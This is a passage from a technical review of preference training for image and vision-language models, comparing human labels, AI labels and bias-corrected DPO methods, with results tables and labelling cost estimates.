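DDPO recovers most of the loss. But random flips don't favour any kind of answer, so the first three rows measure resistance to noise rather than to systematic error. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the human-labelled fifth. In the win-rate example, AI labels from a labeller that is right 60% of the time added almost nothing, so the human labels may account for nearly all of DDPO's advantage.

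DIPO's results are less clear. With randomly flipped labels, it beat its uncorrected counterpart on summaries, 71.7% to 66.2%, but a simpler uncorrected method that needs no new answers during training reached 73.1%. Automatic judges scored all of these tests. In the test with a weak labeler, the judge was the same model that had stood in for human labelers, which could favour DDPO.

### A test with image generators

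Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied the same correction to models that generate images from text. In this setting a preference pair consists of two pictures for one prompt, and the DPO loss compares how well the model removes noise from each. Pham and colleagues show that the corrected loss amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label $\hat z$, while a pair with a human label $z$ gets

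$$\hat z + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat z)$$

where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of pairs with and without human labels. If the two labels agree, nothing changes. If the AI label is 1, the human label is 0 and a quarter of the pairs have human labels, the new label is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. The training step then pushes against the AI label several times as hard as usual, to make up for similar errors in pairs that nobody checked.

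With 200 human labels among 10,000 pairs, the factor would be 50 and the label would be −49. At 76% agreement, about 48 pairs would have labels this extreme. Because no prediction between 0 and 1 can match such a label, training would keep pushing the model's predictions for these pairs towards it, and a model that sees them repeatedly could memorise them.

Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs with human labels and kept the labels on 1,250. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, labelled the rest. It agreed with people on slightly more than 80% of a separate sample. The table shows PickScore results for two image generators. PickScore is an automatic score from a model trained on human choices between pictures.

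| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from CLIP, DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

On SDXL, the results fit the theory well. With Qwen's labels, DeDPO matches training on four times as many human labels. CLIP agrees with people about half the time, no better than chance, and adding its labels to the 1,250 human ones doesn't improve the results.

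On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, CLIP's near-random labels helped as much as Qwen's, which the theory can't explain. The gain there must come from something other than information in the labels, perhaps the altered loss or variation between training runs. On another dataset, the DPO variants differed by at most 0.16 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.11 on SDXL, and using 5,000 human labels was hardly better than using 1,250.

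Adding more AI labels to a fixed set of human labels soon stopped helping. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO scored 21.91 with about 3,000 AI-labelled pairs, 21.96 with 38,000 and 21.89 with 98,000, while ordinary DPO peaked at 8,000 pairs and then declined. This is consistent with the human labels limiting how precise the correction can be.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pictures for 200 prompts. It chose DeDPO's over those of the model trained on 5,000 human labels in about 57% of cases, and many of the rest were ties. People didn't rate the pictures, so the result may reflect preferences that Gemini and Qwen share.

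### What carries over to vision-language models

The correction for win rates applies unchanged to answers about images, since it requires only a random sample of human labels. The proof that the corrected loss is unbiased doesn't depend on the kind of data either. But DeDPO used a vision-language model only as a labeler, and Xia and colleagues ran experiments only on text, so neither study shows whether the correction reduces hallucination in vision-language models.

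Rare visual errors are likely to be the hardest to correct. If rolled-up blankets appear in 1% of the pairs, a random sample of 200 pairs contains two with blankets on average, and none in 13% of cases. Researchers would have to suspect such an error in advance and sample more of those images to correct it.

If the labeler approves a growing share of the errors that remain after each round of feedback, human labels from the first round understate its bias, so each round needs a new sample. For self-labelling, Pham and colleagues also require the labeler to learn from different data than the trained model. If the labeler has already learned from the human-labelled pairs, its preferences will match the human labels on those pairs and the correction will shrink towards zero.

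Adding human data to AI feedback can also help. In *RLAIF-V*, adding the human corrections from RLHF-V further reduced false objects in descriptions, but so did adding HA-DPO's rule-built pairs. The human corrections may have covered errors that the AI labeler missed, but they also came with different answers, so the benefit may not be due to human judgement.

### The case for large-scale human annotation

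Zhang and colleagues argue in *MM-RLHF* that people should label the whole dataset. Most earlier human-labelled sets were much smaller. The largest other set listed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) is M-HalDetect, in which people marked hallucinations clause by clause in 16,000 examples.

For MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues reduced 10 million questions to about 30,000. They sorted the images into 100 groups by similarity and drew questions from every group. About 24,000 of the final questions are about single images, 4,200 are about videos and 2,000 test safety. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethical considerations, the same scales GPT-4V used for VLFeedback. They also ranked the answers to each question and gave reasons. Eight specialists supervised the work, and poor annotations were redone.

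The next table shows some results for LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on WildVision, a conversation test | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, average of six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| High-resolution images (MME-RealWorld, English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Descriptions with a false object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
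| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |

The model became much better at conversation and much safer, but it hallucinated almost as often as before. RLAIF-V used no human preference labels and cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image by about four fifths. These results show that a large amount of careful human ranking doesn't by itself solve hallucination, the problem on which AI feedback has worked best. However, the two projects used different models and questions, so the comparison doesn't show that AI labelers check facts better than people.

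Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons for not using models as labelers. Models miss small differences between answers, and they handle defective questions badly. For example, one geometry problem leaves out information needed to calculate the requested length of a line. GPT-4o ranked an answer with a wrong calculation highest, while the human annotators noted that the problem can't be solved.

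Their test of the first reason uses 170 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 74% of them, and a reward model trained on MM-RLHF agreed on 85%. GPT-4o did best on questions that call for long answers (95%) and much worse on multiple choice (69%) and questions that call for short answers (56%). Multiple-choice answers need no judge if the correct option is known. The test counts the annotators' choices as correct by definition, and without a figure for how often two annotators agree, we can't tell from the 74% how far GPT-4o falls short of a person.

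MM-RLHF also compared human rankings with self-improvement, in which the model generated eight answers per question and a reward model ranked them. The human-labelled data gave much better results, but its answers came from stronger models. For some difficult questions, all eight of the model's own answers were wrong, so no labeler, human or AI, could have picked a good one. MM-RLHF's annotators could write the correct answer themselves instead of only choosing between two.

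### Where people set the standard

For questions of safety, tone or cultural meaning, unlike factual checks, the judgement of some group of people is itself the standard.

On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 70% of the time, so a model can apparently replace one more annotator there. But if people disagree on three pairs in ten, more labels from people or models can't settle where the limit on acceptable answers should be. Someone has to decide that, as Bai and colleagues did by writing principles for Constitutional AI, and a model can then apply the decision.

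Models still apply such limits unreliably. On the safety pairs in MM-RLHF's test, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 72% of the time. There were probably 29 pairs, judging by the percentages, which gives a 95% interval of 54–85%. Training on human labels didn't solve the problem either. The reward model trained on them agreed with the annotators 66% of the time, and only 69% when it received their written comments.

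Cultural meaning is harder to test. A person dressed in white at a ceremony may be a bride or a mourner, depending on the country, and an AI labeler may default to whichever is more common in its training data. Idioms provide some indirect evidence. The models that Omar and colleagues tested agreed with the human majority on only about 54% of them. Tone depends even more on the audience. A joke that suits a holiday photograph may be hurtful in a caption for a funeral. Labels for cultural meaning and tone would have to come from the people who will read the answers.

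In medical imaging, a diagnosis is a fact, but few people can check it. Developers often avoid preference labels by comparing a model's answers with known ones. *KEPO* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 600 medical examples, with one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the required format. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model for reports that scored well on RadCliQ, an automatic measure that rates a report's quality by comparing it with a reference report. With both methods, doctors don't have to compare answers, but someone qualified still has to supply the correct diagnosis or the reference report. Neither paper provides evidence that an AI labeler could choose the better of two reports by looking at the scan.

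### What developers use

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that most leading vision-language models had only learned to imitate example answers, without thorough preference training. Some developers did use human preferences. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* reports that annotators for Llama 3.1 rated answers from several models on a seven-point scale and could edit the preferred one.

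By November 2025, at least one major family of open models used reinforcement learning as a standard training stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages after the initial training: imitating example answers, learning from a stronger model with text-only data, and reinforcement learning. The last stage includes mathematics, reading text in images, locating objects and following instructions. For the first three tasks, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, so the reward may not need human or AI preferences.

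A program can only partly check the answers to many questions about images. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Huawei, therefore splits the assessment of each answer into separate criteria. For criteria with a definite solution, a language model extracts the relevant part of the answer and a fixed program checks it. A model judges the other criteria. For a question about a chart, a program could check the value of a bar, and a model could judge whether the explanation is clear. With this method, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B improved by an average of 4.7 points across 15 benchmarks, more than with rewards that check only whole tasks.

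Such systems still use model judges but rely on them less than RLAIF-V, where the judges decided every label. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training text-only models is robust to erroneous rewards, but it also says that rewards based on separate criteria depend strongly on the judge's quality.

### What a label costs

Li and colleagues paid 0.4 cents to score four answers with GPT-4V, while Sun and colleagues paid 30 cents for one human comparison. MM-RLHF's annotators took over eight minutes on average for a question with a long answer, which would cost at least $2 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Four ranked answers yield up to six pairs, so each pair would cost at least 33 cents. That is close to the price of a simple comparison, and the annotators also provide scores and reasons.

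For everyday photographs, a developer can afford human labels for a correction and, in many cases, for the full set. At 30 cents each, the 200 labels for a correction cost $60, or $240 with a new sample for each of four rounds, and labelling 10,000 pairs costs $3,000. Specialist images cost much more to label. If a radiologist needs five minutes per pair and charges $150 an hour, 200 labels cost $2,500 and 10,000 cost $125,000.
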